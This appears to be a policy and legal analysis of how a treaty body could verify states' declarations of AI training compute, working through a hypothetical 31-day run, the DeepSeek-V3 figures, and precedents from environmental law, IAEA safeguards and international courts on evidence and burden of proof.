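The treaty body should keep every version of the declaration, with its date. Otherwise a state could replace an estimate that had become inconvenient, and nobody could compare the final figure with the original.

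Corrections made after a rival has asked a question are the hardest to deal with. Treating every correction as a confession would lead states to hide small mistakes, but if corrections carried no penalty, a state could file a low figure and revise it only if someone noticed. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a correction without penalty if the state volunteers it, and to demand supporting records if it comes after a question.

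### Fixing a record without revealing it

A state may be willing to keep detailed records but not to let a rival read them. A cryptographic commitment lets it commit to their contents without revealing them. The state runs its records through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The state gives the hash to the treaty body before the run. In a later dispute, the state hands over the records, and the treaty body recalculates the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

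The state should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Without one, a rival could guess likely parameter counts and hash each guess until it found a match. The treaty should also allow only one commitment for each version of a declaration, or a state could commit to several records and later reveal whichever suited it best.

A commitment proves that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but the record may have been false from the beginning. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to connect the record to what the chips did. It works in four steps:

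1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the model's parameters (also called weights) in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the snapshot for inspectors to find.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. It gives inspectors a hash of the transcript.
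3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each snapshot.
4. The developer loads the transcript onto a small, isolated group of computers that both sides trust. Inspectors check it against the hash, then repeat short stretches of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

Repeating the training should closely reproduce the saved result, but small hardware variations prevent an exact match. If the transcript passes, inspectors can calculate the run's compute from the model's size and the number of steps instead of trusting the declared total.

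Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to its settings and data at the start of training, before it can know what the random snapshots will contain. This makes it harder to invent a transcript that fits the snapshots. The method works less well for some reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. Another rule would require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce, so that a developer could not report one long run as several short ones.

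The low cap means that such a system requires many inspections. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to examine about 7,600 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of twice the cap within a month. Shavit leaves open how to prove that a transcript is genuine. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier tests of this kind, and a government might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the run.

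### What researchers have built since

Several groups have since built systems for committing to training records and checking them, though not for arms control. In *SciCheck* (2026), which is meant for checking scientific work, the developer divides a run into segments and commits to the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data. The verifier then draws segments at random and reruns them. The draw depends on information that does not exist until after the commitment, so the developer cannot prepare only the segments that the verifier will check. *OVIG* (2026) also places the commitment before the draw.

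Inspectors can often catch fakes with a small sample. If a developer had faked a tenth of its segments and inspectors repeated 20 chosen at random, they would find at least one fake about 88 per cent of the time. If the run had 1,000 segments of equal length, the check would use 2 per cent of the original compute. For the example run that is 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about a month's work for 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

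*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that creates a signed record of every training step and repeats a few randomly chosen steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. However, the practical version signs the record with disguised software on the developer's own machines, and assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter what the software does. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a government could assign its best hackers to breaking the software.

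A zero-knowledge proof would make some of this trust unnecessary. It proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove that its training followed the committed code without showing anyone the code. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes what a developer might publish: hashes of the data, the starting model and a description of the run, together with the proofs. But according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training, and Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow to be practical.

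None of these tests involved one state trying to deceive another. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many of the technologies needed for verification had yet to be built or stress-tested, and they wanted better ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. But governments could begin filing hashes now and keep the underlying records until inspectors have better tools to check them.

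### A state's own report as evidence against it

American water pollution law has long used self-reporting. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which usually sets numerical limits. The factory must test its own wastewater and file the results in regular monitoring reports. If a report shows a discharge above the limit, the government or private citizens can use it as evidence in court.

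In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), an environmental group used an oil company's own reports to show that the company's California refinery had violated its permit. The company replied that sampling errors had caused some of the high readings. The trial court accepted this, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not use sampling error to contradict its own reports, because that would reward careless laboratory work and weaken the system of self-monitoring. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 1988 so that the appeals court could reconsider a different issue, and the appeals court reinstated it later that year.

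The Third Circuit took a different view in *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004). A steel company argued that its laboratory had overstated the amount of zinc in its waste water. The court allowed the defence because the law punishes a company for discharging too much zinc, and a company that overstated its zinc may not have done so. But a discharger that claims its report was wrong bears the burden of persuasion, whereas under the Ninth Circuit's approach the report settles the matter.

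The Third Circuit's rule looks fairer for training runs, at least for final figures, because the declaring state has the logs and can show that it counted something twice or used the wrong number format. Neither rule suits an advance estimate, since the state never claimed to have measured anything.

A treaty could not copy either rule unchanged, partly because a state's declaration would contain different information from the American companies' reports. The companies had reported readings above their limits, so the reports themselves showed a violation. A state is unlikely to declare a run above the cap. By declaring a run, it would admit that a particular developer trained a model on particular chips, but the accuser would still have to show that the run's total compute exceeded the cap.

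The companies also had no choice about the law or the court. A company that knowingly files a false monitoring report can face criminal prosecution. Under the draft treaty, however, either the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. A state that did not want its reports used against it could refuse to join or withdraw later.

A government's declaration would often pass on figures from a private developer, whereas Union Oil and Allegheny Ludlum reported on their own factories. If the figures proved false, the government could say that the developer had deceived it. A treaty could prevent this from becoming a complete defence by making the state responsible for the accuracy of every declaration it files, whoever supplied the numbers.

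International courts already give weight to what states admit. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated statements by senior officials as particularly valuable evidence when the statements acknowledged facts unfavourable to the officials' own state. A signed declaration of chips and dates would be a strong admission of those facts. But the state would have to prove any error in its final total only if the treaty said so.

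## Reconciling the declared figure with observed evidence

A business reconciles its accounts by comparing its own books with the bank's statement and explaining every difference. A treaty body could treat a declared training run in much the same way, in five steps:

1. Estimate the size of the run from evidence that did not come from the declaration.
2. Subtract the declared figure.
3. Allow for measurement error.
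4. Hear the declaring state's explanation for the rest and check it against records.
5. State the residual, which is whatever neither error nor an accepted explanation accounts for.

Analysts should finish their own estimate before they see the declared total, because knowing it may lead them to pick assumptions that reproduce it. They should also set the margin of error before the state explains itself, because afterwards each side would argue for the one that suited it.

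### A 20-day run that took 31 days

Suppose the state with 1,024 H100s had declared a 20-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, for a model with 20 billion active parameters and 5.83 trillion training tokens. The two formulas agree:

1,024 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 1,728,000 seconds × 0.40 ≈ 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP

6 × 20 billion parameters × 5.83 trillion tokens ≈ 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Observers then find that the chips were busy for 31 days. That finding alone would be consistent with any total from 5.4 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but because there is a declaration, the treaty body can ask what the chips were doing for the 11 days the declaration doesn't account for.

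The first comparison should be in chip-days, because observers can count chips and days but would have to guess utilisation. The state declared 20,480 chip-days and the observers counted 31,744, a difference of 11,264. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the observers had counted 5 per cent too many chips and one day too many, the true figure would be about 29,200 chip-days, or 8,700 more than declared.

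The significance of the difference depends on how the developer used the extra days. If it kept training at 40 per cent utilisation, those days added about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would be 1.09 × 10²⁴, and the run would have passed the cap around the middle of the 29th day. But if the developer did only the declared training and it went slowly, the total is still 7.0 × 10²³ and utilisation averaged about 26 per cent. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, so neither figure would look unusual to someone who had not read the declaration.

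The chips may also have finished the declared run on time and then done something else. Running finished models for customers would add nothing to the total. Training a second model for 11 days would not breach the cap either, but that run would use 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the reporting tier, so the state should have declared it.

### Records that separate the explanations

Each explanation would leave different records:

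| Record | One slower run | Training continued past day 20 | Other work after day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by day 20 | 3.8 trillion | 5.83 trillion | 5.83 trillion |
| Tokens processed by day 31 | 5.83 trillion | About 9 trillion | 5.83 trillion |
| Date of the final model | Day 31 | Day 31 | Day 20 |
| Power use and network traffic | Similar throughout | Similar throughout | Probably a change around day 20 |
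| Total for the declared model | 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP |

The checkpoint saved nearest to day 20 is probably the most useful record. In a slow run, the model would have been about two-thirds of the way through its data by then. If the developer had filed a hash of each checkpoint when it was saved, it could not replace the day-20 checkpoint without detection after a rival started asking questions.

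Power records are harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. The relationship between power and computation depends on the number format, the cooling and how much data the chip moves in and out of memory. The time of day can also matter, as Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 or 2 per cent between day and night. Power records would therefore be better evidence that the chips changed tasks on day 20 than of how many operations they performed.

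Outside measurements can also include work that the standard formula leaves out. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the work for each token from six operations per parameter to about eight. In the example run, the chips would perform 9.3 × 10²³ operations, while the formula would still give 7.0 × 10²³. An analyst who estimated operations from power use could find a third more than the state declared, even though the state had hidden nothing. The treaty has to specify whether repeated operations count.

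If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company will have its own billing and performance records. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use these records to check a developer's figures without relying on the developer. They note that this is less helpful if the two companies are closely linked. A treaty adds a further difficulty, because both companies may answer to the accused government.

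The state has to show both that the run was slow and why it was slow. Repair logs for a faulty network would be a good start. Baker and colleagues treat an unnecessarily slow workload as a warning sign, because the chips may have been doing undeclared work at the same time. If this cluster could have sustained 40 per cent, a declared run at 26 per cent leaves enough unused capacity for another 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training, the same amount as in the 11 extra days.

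### Stating the residual

Suppose the state's logs show that the chips lost the equivalent of four days to a network fault, and billing records show that they ran customers' workloads for two more. If inspectors accept both explanations, five of the 11 days, or 5,120 chip-days, remain unexplained.

The declared total is 3 × 10²³ FLOP below the cap of 10²⁴. Training through the five unexplained days would add 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation or 2.6 × 10²³ at 60 per cent, which is not enough to reach the cap in either case. The treaty body could fairly find that the state has not fully explained its declaration, but that the unexplained time was too short for a breach at any usual utilisation.

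If the state had explained nothing, all 11 days would count as extra training, and the run would exceed the cap at any utilisation above about 31 per cent. To rule out a breach at 60 per cent utilisation, the state would have to account for at least 5.3 of those days. If it could not, the outcome would depend on the treaty's rules on burden of proof.

The size of the residual also affects how much further investigation is reasonable. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The treaty body would first ask for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts. It could then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, by interviewing more staff or checking more chips. If that failed, it could ask for access to information that is normally confidential. In extreme cases, it could demand that the state switch off the chips during the investigation,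 or impose a partial penalty. A five-day residual that is too small to hide a breach would hardly justify switching off a data centre.

### How much error to allow

The report by Erben and colleagues gives three very different measures of error. The smallest, about 6 per cent, is the gap between the simple formula and the more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1. Estimates from hardware and estimates from the model's size and data can differ by up to a factor of two, although analysts had to guess some of the inputs. In a comparison of 23 such pairs, the average difference was a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between a developer's own two estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

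The tenfold test is too weak for a run near a cap. An estimate would have to reach 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the legal limit, before it contradicted the example declaration. Even a twofold test would allow an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The tests make more sense under the EU's AI Act, where crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings extra duties but does not make a model illegal. A regulator there may also have very little information, whereas a treaty body with the developer's logs should be able to estimate compute to well within a factor of two.

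Erben and colleagues also recommend combining the two estimates into a single figure using the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the smaller number. This is sensible if both estimates are honest attempts to measure the same thing, but it could hide a violation. The harmonic mean of the declared 7.0 × 10²³ and a hardware estimate of 1.09 × 10²⁴ is 8.5 × 10²³, which is below the cap. The treaty body should therefore investigate the gap between the estimates instead of averaging them.

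The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should meet their duties under the Act. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, developers must keep records of how they estimated compute and may use any method accurate to within 30 per cent. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports the same margin for both the hardware method and the method based on the model's design. The margin is a standard for developers' own estimates and was not designed to settle accusations between governments.

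If a treaty adopted a fixed margin, a run near the cap could be legal or illegal depending on the margin alone:

| Allowed error | Estimates below this are clearly legal | Estimates above this clearly breach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30 per cent | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Factor of two | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Suppose the treaty body concludes that the developer did keep training for all 31 days, and estimates the total at 1.09 × 10²⁴. If the estimate has a 6 per cent margin of error, the body has found a breach, but if the margin is 30 per cent, the case is undecided.

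The margin could also change the finding about the five-day residual. That finding was based on the declared run using exactly 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP. If it used 6 per cent more, and the developer trained at 60 per cent utilisation for the five unexplained days, the total would be just over 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty body could then no longer rule out a breach, although a breach would require an unlikely combination of a low declaration and very efficient hidden training.

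A margin that favours the state also raises the effective cap. If the treaty body never finds a breach below 1.4 × 10²⁴, a developer can plan a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ and expect no finding against it. Setting the margin against the state avoids this, but then nobody could safely declare a run above 7.7 × 10²³. A compromise would be to calculate the error case by case. A run with complete logs and sealed power meters should have a much smaller allowance than one that analysts observed only by satellite.

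The treaty body should also look for patterns across runs. If ten declarations from one state are all 8 per cent below the inspectors' estimates, each might pass a 30 per cent test, but random error would rarely make all ten too low. The likely cause is a difference in counting rules or deliberate under-reporting, and comparing the methods should show which.

### A public test with DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures about its DeepSeek-V3 model in December 2024 for anyone to try to reconcile them. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The main training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on all 2,048 chips.

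The model's size and data give:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the 16-bit peak speed, 2.664 million chip-hours could have produced at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two figures agree if utilisation was about 35 per cent, which is well within the usual range. The run would have been more than three times the draft treaty's cap.

The number format complicates this. DeepSeek did much of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high, and some at higher precision. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17 per cent, slightly below the usual range. An inspector could therefore find the same run normal or suspiciously slow depending on which peak speed they used. When an analyst cannot separate mixed formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format as a cautious assumption. An outsider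 who did this and assumed 35 per cent utilisation would estimate 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the figure calculated from the model's size and data.

DeepSeek's published total of 2.788 million chip-hours also covers only the official training, including 119,000 hours to let the model handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The company says it leaves out earlier research and small experiments with the model's design, training methods and data. Someone who measured everything DeepSeek's chips did that year would find more hours, but that would not make the published figure false. Under the draft treaty, however, some of those experiments could count towards the run's total.

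The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek supplied nearly all the numbers. A dishonest developer could choose a token count that fits its chip-hours. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing figures from the same developer cannot expose a carefully prepared fraud. Outsiders can check the parameter count, since DeepSeek released the model, but they would need independent evidence, such as electricity records, to confirm the number of tokens or chip-hours.

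### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar problems for decades. A state that accepts safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to keep accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The operator of each plant records what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures everything in stock. The difference between the books and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for:

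material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50. It should have 90 kilograms left. If the operator measures 88.5, then 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the plutonium, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Accountants therefore compare the gap with the error they expect from the plant's instruments. A gap of 1.5 kilograms is unremarkable if the typical error is 1 kilogram, but the operator needs to explain it if the typical error is 0.2 kilograms.

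The size of the plant matters too. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. If a large plant processes 8 tonnes a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. The accounts could balance within that margin and still not rule out a serious theft, which is why inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

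An operator who steals plutonium can also falsify the books to make them balance. Inspectors guard against this by measuring a random sample of the stock themselves. Suppose the operator in the example falsely reports a closing stock of 90 kilograms, so that nothing appears to be missing. If the inspectors' samples contain on average 3 per cent less plutonium than the operator claims, the real stock is probably about 87.3 kilograms, and 2.7 are missing. The inspectors correct the operator's balance by this amount. They must allow for error in the correction too, since their instruments are imperfect and the sample may be unrepresentative.

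A treaty body could draw up a similar balance for a data centre:

unaccounted chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared training − other verified work − verified idle time

The 1,024 chips could run for about 762,000 chip-hours over 31 days. The state declared 492,000 for training, which leaves about 270,000 for it to explain. Baker and colleagues think chips are easier to account for than most other things AI developers need. High-end AI chips have fewer unrelated uses than electricity and take up far more space than data or algorithms. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour.

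The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker when inspectors need to check a doubtful result. Plutonium remains in the plant, and one of the IAEA's usual responses to ambiguous accounts is to have the whole stock measured again, although this is slow and expensive. A treaty body cannot remeasure last month's chip-hours, so it can examine only what they left behind, such as logs, meter readings, checkpoints and the finished model. If nobody installed reliable meters before the run, an honest state may have no convincing way to show what its chips were doing.

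### North Korea's plutonium declaration

In May 1992, soon after its safeguards agreement took effect, North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. The country said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors at the Yongbyon plant took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust on the equipment.

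The IAEA used the samples to estimate when the plutonium had been separated from spent fuel. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of americium to plutonium indicates how long ago the separation took place. According to the IAEA's analysis, North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

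The IAEA concluded that there was plutonium it had not seen, but it could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms. It asked to inspect two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, where further samples might have settled the question. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inspectors could tell that North Korea's declaration was wrong without knowing the total amount of plutonium, because it described a single operation in a single year and the chemistry contradicted that. If North Korea had declared only a total of under 100 grams, with no dates, the age of the samples would have been much less damaging. A training declaration with dates and planned checkpoints could be tested in the same way. A checkpoint already trained on 7 trillion tokens would disprove the example declaration of 5.83 trillion, even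 if nobody knew how many chips were involved.

But a false declaration does not always mean a large violation. The samples showed that North Korea's account of its past was untrue, but not that it had enough plutonium for a bomb. Similarly, a model trained on 7 trillion tokens would have used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula. The state would have filed a false figure, but the checkpoint alone would not prove that the run exceeded the cap.

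### Separate checks for declared and undeclared use

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Baker and colleagues begin from the same distinction in their plan for verifying AI agreements, and arrive at four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the state described it?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did known data centres do any other large-scale work?
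- Does the state have large groups of AI chips that it never declared?

The plan's "six layers" are six kinds of evidence inspectors could use to answer these questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues want the layers to be largely independent, so that a state defeating one still has to worry about the rest. They also point out that a state planning to cheat will look for the question inspectors are worst at answering, so excellent checks on declared runs are of limited value if nobody looks for hidden data centres.

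In the example, the 11 extra days raise the third question. Re-running the declared training could confirm that the state carried it out, but inspectors would still have to find out what else the chips were used for.

One way to answer the third question is to assume that the declared training ran efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours it should have needed. At 50 per cent utilisation, 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 393,000 chip-hours, which leaves 369,000 of the observed 762,000 unaccounted for. This assumption makes it hard to hide training behind a false claim of inefficiency, but it can also produce false alarms. If the state had finished in 20 days at 40 per cent utilisation, exactly as declared, almost 100,000 chip-hours would still appear unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the utilisation the developer could achieve, and perhaps helping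 honest developers to reach it. Testing the declared utilisation before the run starts would also make the later comparison fairer.

Another method is to monitor the chips' physical behaviour for changes. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which inspectors briefly read the code while measuring the chips' power use. Afterwards the inspectors check only that the power pattern stays close to that measurement, so the developer does not have to keep showing them its code. Without that initial access, a government could slow its training by 20 per cent to disguise it as something else.

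Errors in the different checks can add up. A state might under-report a declared run by 2 × 10²³ FLOP and hide another 2 × 10²³ in a neighbouring building, with each amount small enough to pass as error. Baker and colleagues propose a safety buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold. That would be demanding under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. They designed their plan for thousands of chips running for several months, and they expect outside sensors to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. Under the treaty, 1,024 chips can breach the cap in a month.

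### Re-running the declared work

Inspectors can test whether the declared training took place by repeating short stretches of it, as in Shavit's method. In the example, an hour of work by the original 1,024 chips would take 16 similar chips about 64 hours at the same utilisation. Repeating a few stretches from around day 20 would help show whether the model had reached the point the developer claims in its logs.

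Baker and colleagues divide the test into two parts. The declared data and code must produce the declared result, and it must be impractical to produce a convincing record without doing the training. Rerunning a few segments of the training gives good evidence for the first part but not always for the second, because a state could try to construct checkpoints that pass this check. It might also join records from different runs, leaving only a few false transitions that a random sample would probably miss.

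To make forgery harder, inspectors can require a verifiably random data order as well as random starting parameters, so that the developer cannot arrange the data to produce a chosen result. They can also run tests that need little compute on every checkpoint, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters or checking whether the model remembers the data it saw most recently. Baker and colleagues call the existing defences powerful but say researchers have done only limited testing of them. Much reinforcement learning also cannot use a random data order.

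An honest developer may also fail the test, because computers round off numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. AI chips often vary the order to save time, and the small differences can grow as training continues. The developer can use slower methods that always give the same result, or inspectors can measure the normal variation and look for anything larger. In some early experiments, the normal variation was small compared with the differences that cheating produced. Inspectors need to decide on an acceptable difference in advance, for the same reason that they need to settle the margin for total compute.

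The newer re-running systems would also need tests on larger models, because the largest model Liu and Sharma used had a tenth as many parameters as the one in the example.

Re-running is also less useful for showing how long the work took. Sixteen chips in one room have shorter network delays than 1,024 chips in a data centre, so they might reach 40 per cent utilisation even if the original cluster reached only 26 per cent. A state could also exaggerate how much computing its declared work needed, for example by claiming to have repeated calculations that it did only once. Inspectors might reproduce every stretch they chose and still not know whether the chips spent all 31 days on the declared model. To find out, they would need power and network records from the original building.

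## How the burden moves between the parties during a dispute

Those records belong to the accused state or to a company that answers to it. In an international court, whoever asserts a fact has to prove it, and who holds the records would not by itself change that. An accuser that claims a run went over the cap has to prove it did, and an accused state that replies that a network fault slowed the run has to prove the fault.

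International courts have relaxed this rule where one side holds most of the evidence, but they have generally not reversed it. Some inspection treaties go further and let an international body act against a state when the body cannot confirm that the state complied.

### What courts do when one side has the evidence

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), claiming that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia in laying the mines. The court found this unproved because so serious a charge needed much stronger evidence. Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines.

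According to the ICJ's summary of *Corfu Channel* (1949), the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state's control over its territory can prevent others from finding direct proof, so the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania's diplomatic notes showed that it had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court decided that Albania had known about the minelaying and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

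On this reasoning, an accuser would not win a dispute over a training run just because the chips are in its rival's territory. But it could build a case from indirect evidence, including the rival's own statements. The Albanian notes helped to prove what Albania knew about the mines, although they discussed only foreign ships. A declaration of chips, dates and utilisation would be much more specific.

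*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned how far an accused state must help establish the facts. Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river between them. It argued that, given the risk to the river, Uruguay should have to prove that the mill was safe, or at least share the burden equally. The ICJ refused because, although a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty that governed the river, it found nothing in the treaty that reversed the burden of proof. It still expected Uruguay to provide evidence in its possession. Argentina could not prove that the mill polluted the river in breach of the treaty, but it proved that Uruguay had authorised the mill without first informing the two countries' river commission.

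A dispute over training compute could easily end the same way, with a finding that the state broke its duty to report but no finding that it exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues set their cap conservatively because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and accusers are likely to argue that the same caution should put the burden of proof on the accused. *Pulp Mills* weakens that argument, so states that want such a rule would do better to write it into the treaty than to rely on a court to infer it.

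Some scholars are more favourable to reversing the burden of proof. Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, sees a shift under way in who must prove that an activity is harmless. The usual objections to reversal are that states need to know the rules of proof in advance and that international law presumes they are keeping their obligations.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the clearest rule on what happens once an accuser has produced some evidence. In *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), India challenged American limits on its exports of woollen shirts. The WTO's Appellate Body held that India first had to make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to raise a presumption that the limits were unlawful. India did so, and the United States then had to rebut that presumption. It failed, and India therefore won.

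Only the burden of production moves, not the whole burden of proof. In a 1999 dispute over an American trade law, a WTO panel explained that if the evidence was evenly balanced, the defending country would get the benefit of the doubt. A country that answers a prima facie case therefore does not have to prove its innocence, as long as its answer leaves the matter in real doubt.

### Inspection regimes that can act on doubt

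Countries that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements modeled on the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Paragraph 19 of that document allows the IAEA's Board of Governors to report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot confirm that all its nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board does not have to prove that the country diverted anything.

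Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces the wording to the negotiators' fear that the agency could rarely prove diversion. They wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after inspectors had done what they could, but they also wanted to protect states from being reported over trivial matters. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If the state does not take that opportunity, the Board has a further reason to act.

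The Board used the paragraph against North Korea in April 1993, after the country refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. It found that North Korea was not complying with its agreement and, separately, that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. Neither finding required anyone to establish first whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

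Lawyers disagree about how much doubt is enough to act against a state. Ford (2012), in *IAEA Legal Standards*, says that the standard for a report is "fairly low", since the agency need only find that it is not clear enough that no diversion took place. The model agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find a weapon. Carlson argues, more cautiously, that the Board cannot treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion and needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not. If so, a treaty body could not condemn the 31-day run merely because the state had not explained 11 of the days.

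The sharpest critic of the broad reading is the law professor Daniel Joyner, who debated it with Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, in the case of Iran. Joyner argued that the agency may verify only whether a country's declaration is correct, using the procedures in that country's agreement. He argued that if the agency could also demand assurance that there was no undeclared material, it could set any standard of evidence it liked and make Iran prove a negative, which he thought no state would agree to. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the agency's authority to check for undeclared material but reports that some member states have also challenged it.

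Ford replied that the agreement applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material, and that the agency's problem was too little power to investigate. He also argued that stronger inspections protect innocent countries, since an agency that can investigate properly will less often have to report a country only because it could not find out enough. The third participant, verification specialist Andreas Persbo, largely agreed with Ford about the agency's powers, but thought it fair to ask whether Iran had received every reasonable opportunity to resolve the agency's questions before the Board reported it in 2006.

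Even on Joyner's reading, inspectors could ask whether a declared total of 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP was correct. His objection would apply if they asked what else the chips had been doing. The example AI agreement mostly avoids this objection because its members expressly accept verification of "total chip usage" at declared sites. But Joyner's worry about proving a negative would apply again if the accuser alleged the use of an unknown data centre elsewhere.

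The Chemical Weapons Convention puts a more active duty on the accused. Under Article IX, any member may request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state has both "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. It must help inspectors determine whether it has complied, but it need not succeed in proving its innocence. The accuser, in turn, must not make unfounded requests.

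Few real cases show how this would work under pressure. The United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

Article VII(3) of the example AI agreement ties a consequence to doubt more directly than either of the older treaties does. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance that AI chips are not being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This applies even if nobody has found that the state broke the agreement, so in effect whoever wants to run the chips has to make their use verifiable.

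But the rule concerns whether inspectors can verify what the chips are doing now. If nobody can reconstruct last month's work because a power meter broke, the owner could install a new meter and start again, and the dispute over last month would remain unresolved. Switching off one cluster would also cost little for a government with something to hide. If H100s rent for two dollars an hour each, keeping 1,024 of them idle costs about $49,000 a day.

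### The 31-day run under the draft's timetable

Under Article XI of the example agreement, an accuser starts a dispute by notifying the other state, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. For the 31-day run, it should send the declaration, its count of the chips and days, and its margin of error. It can then apply the other state's own forecast of 40 per cent utilisation to all 31 days, which gives 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the cap.

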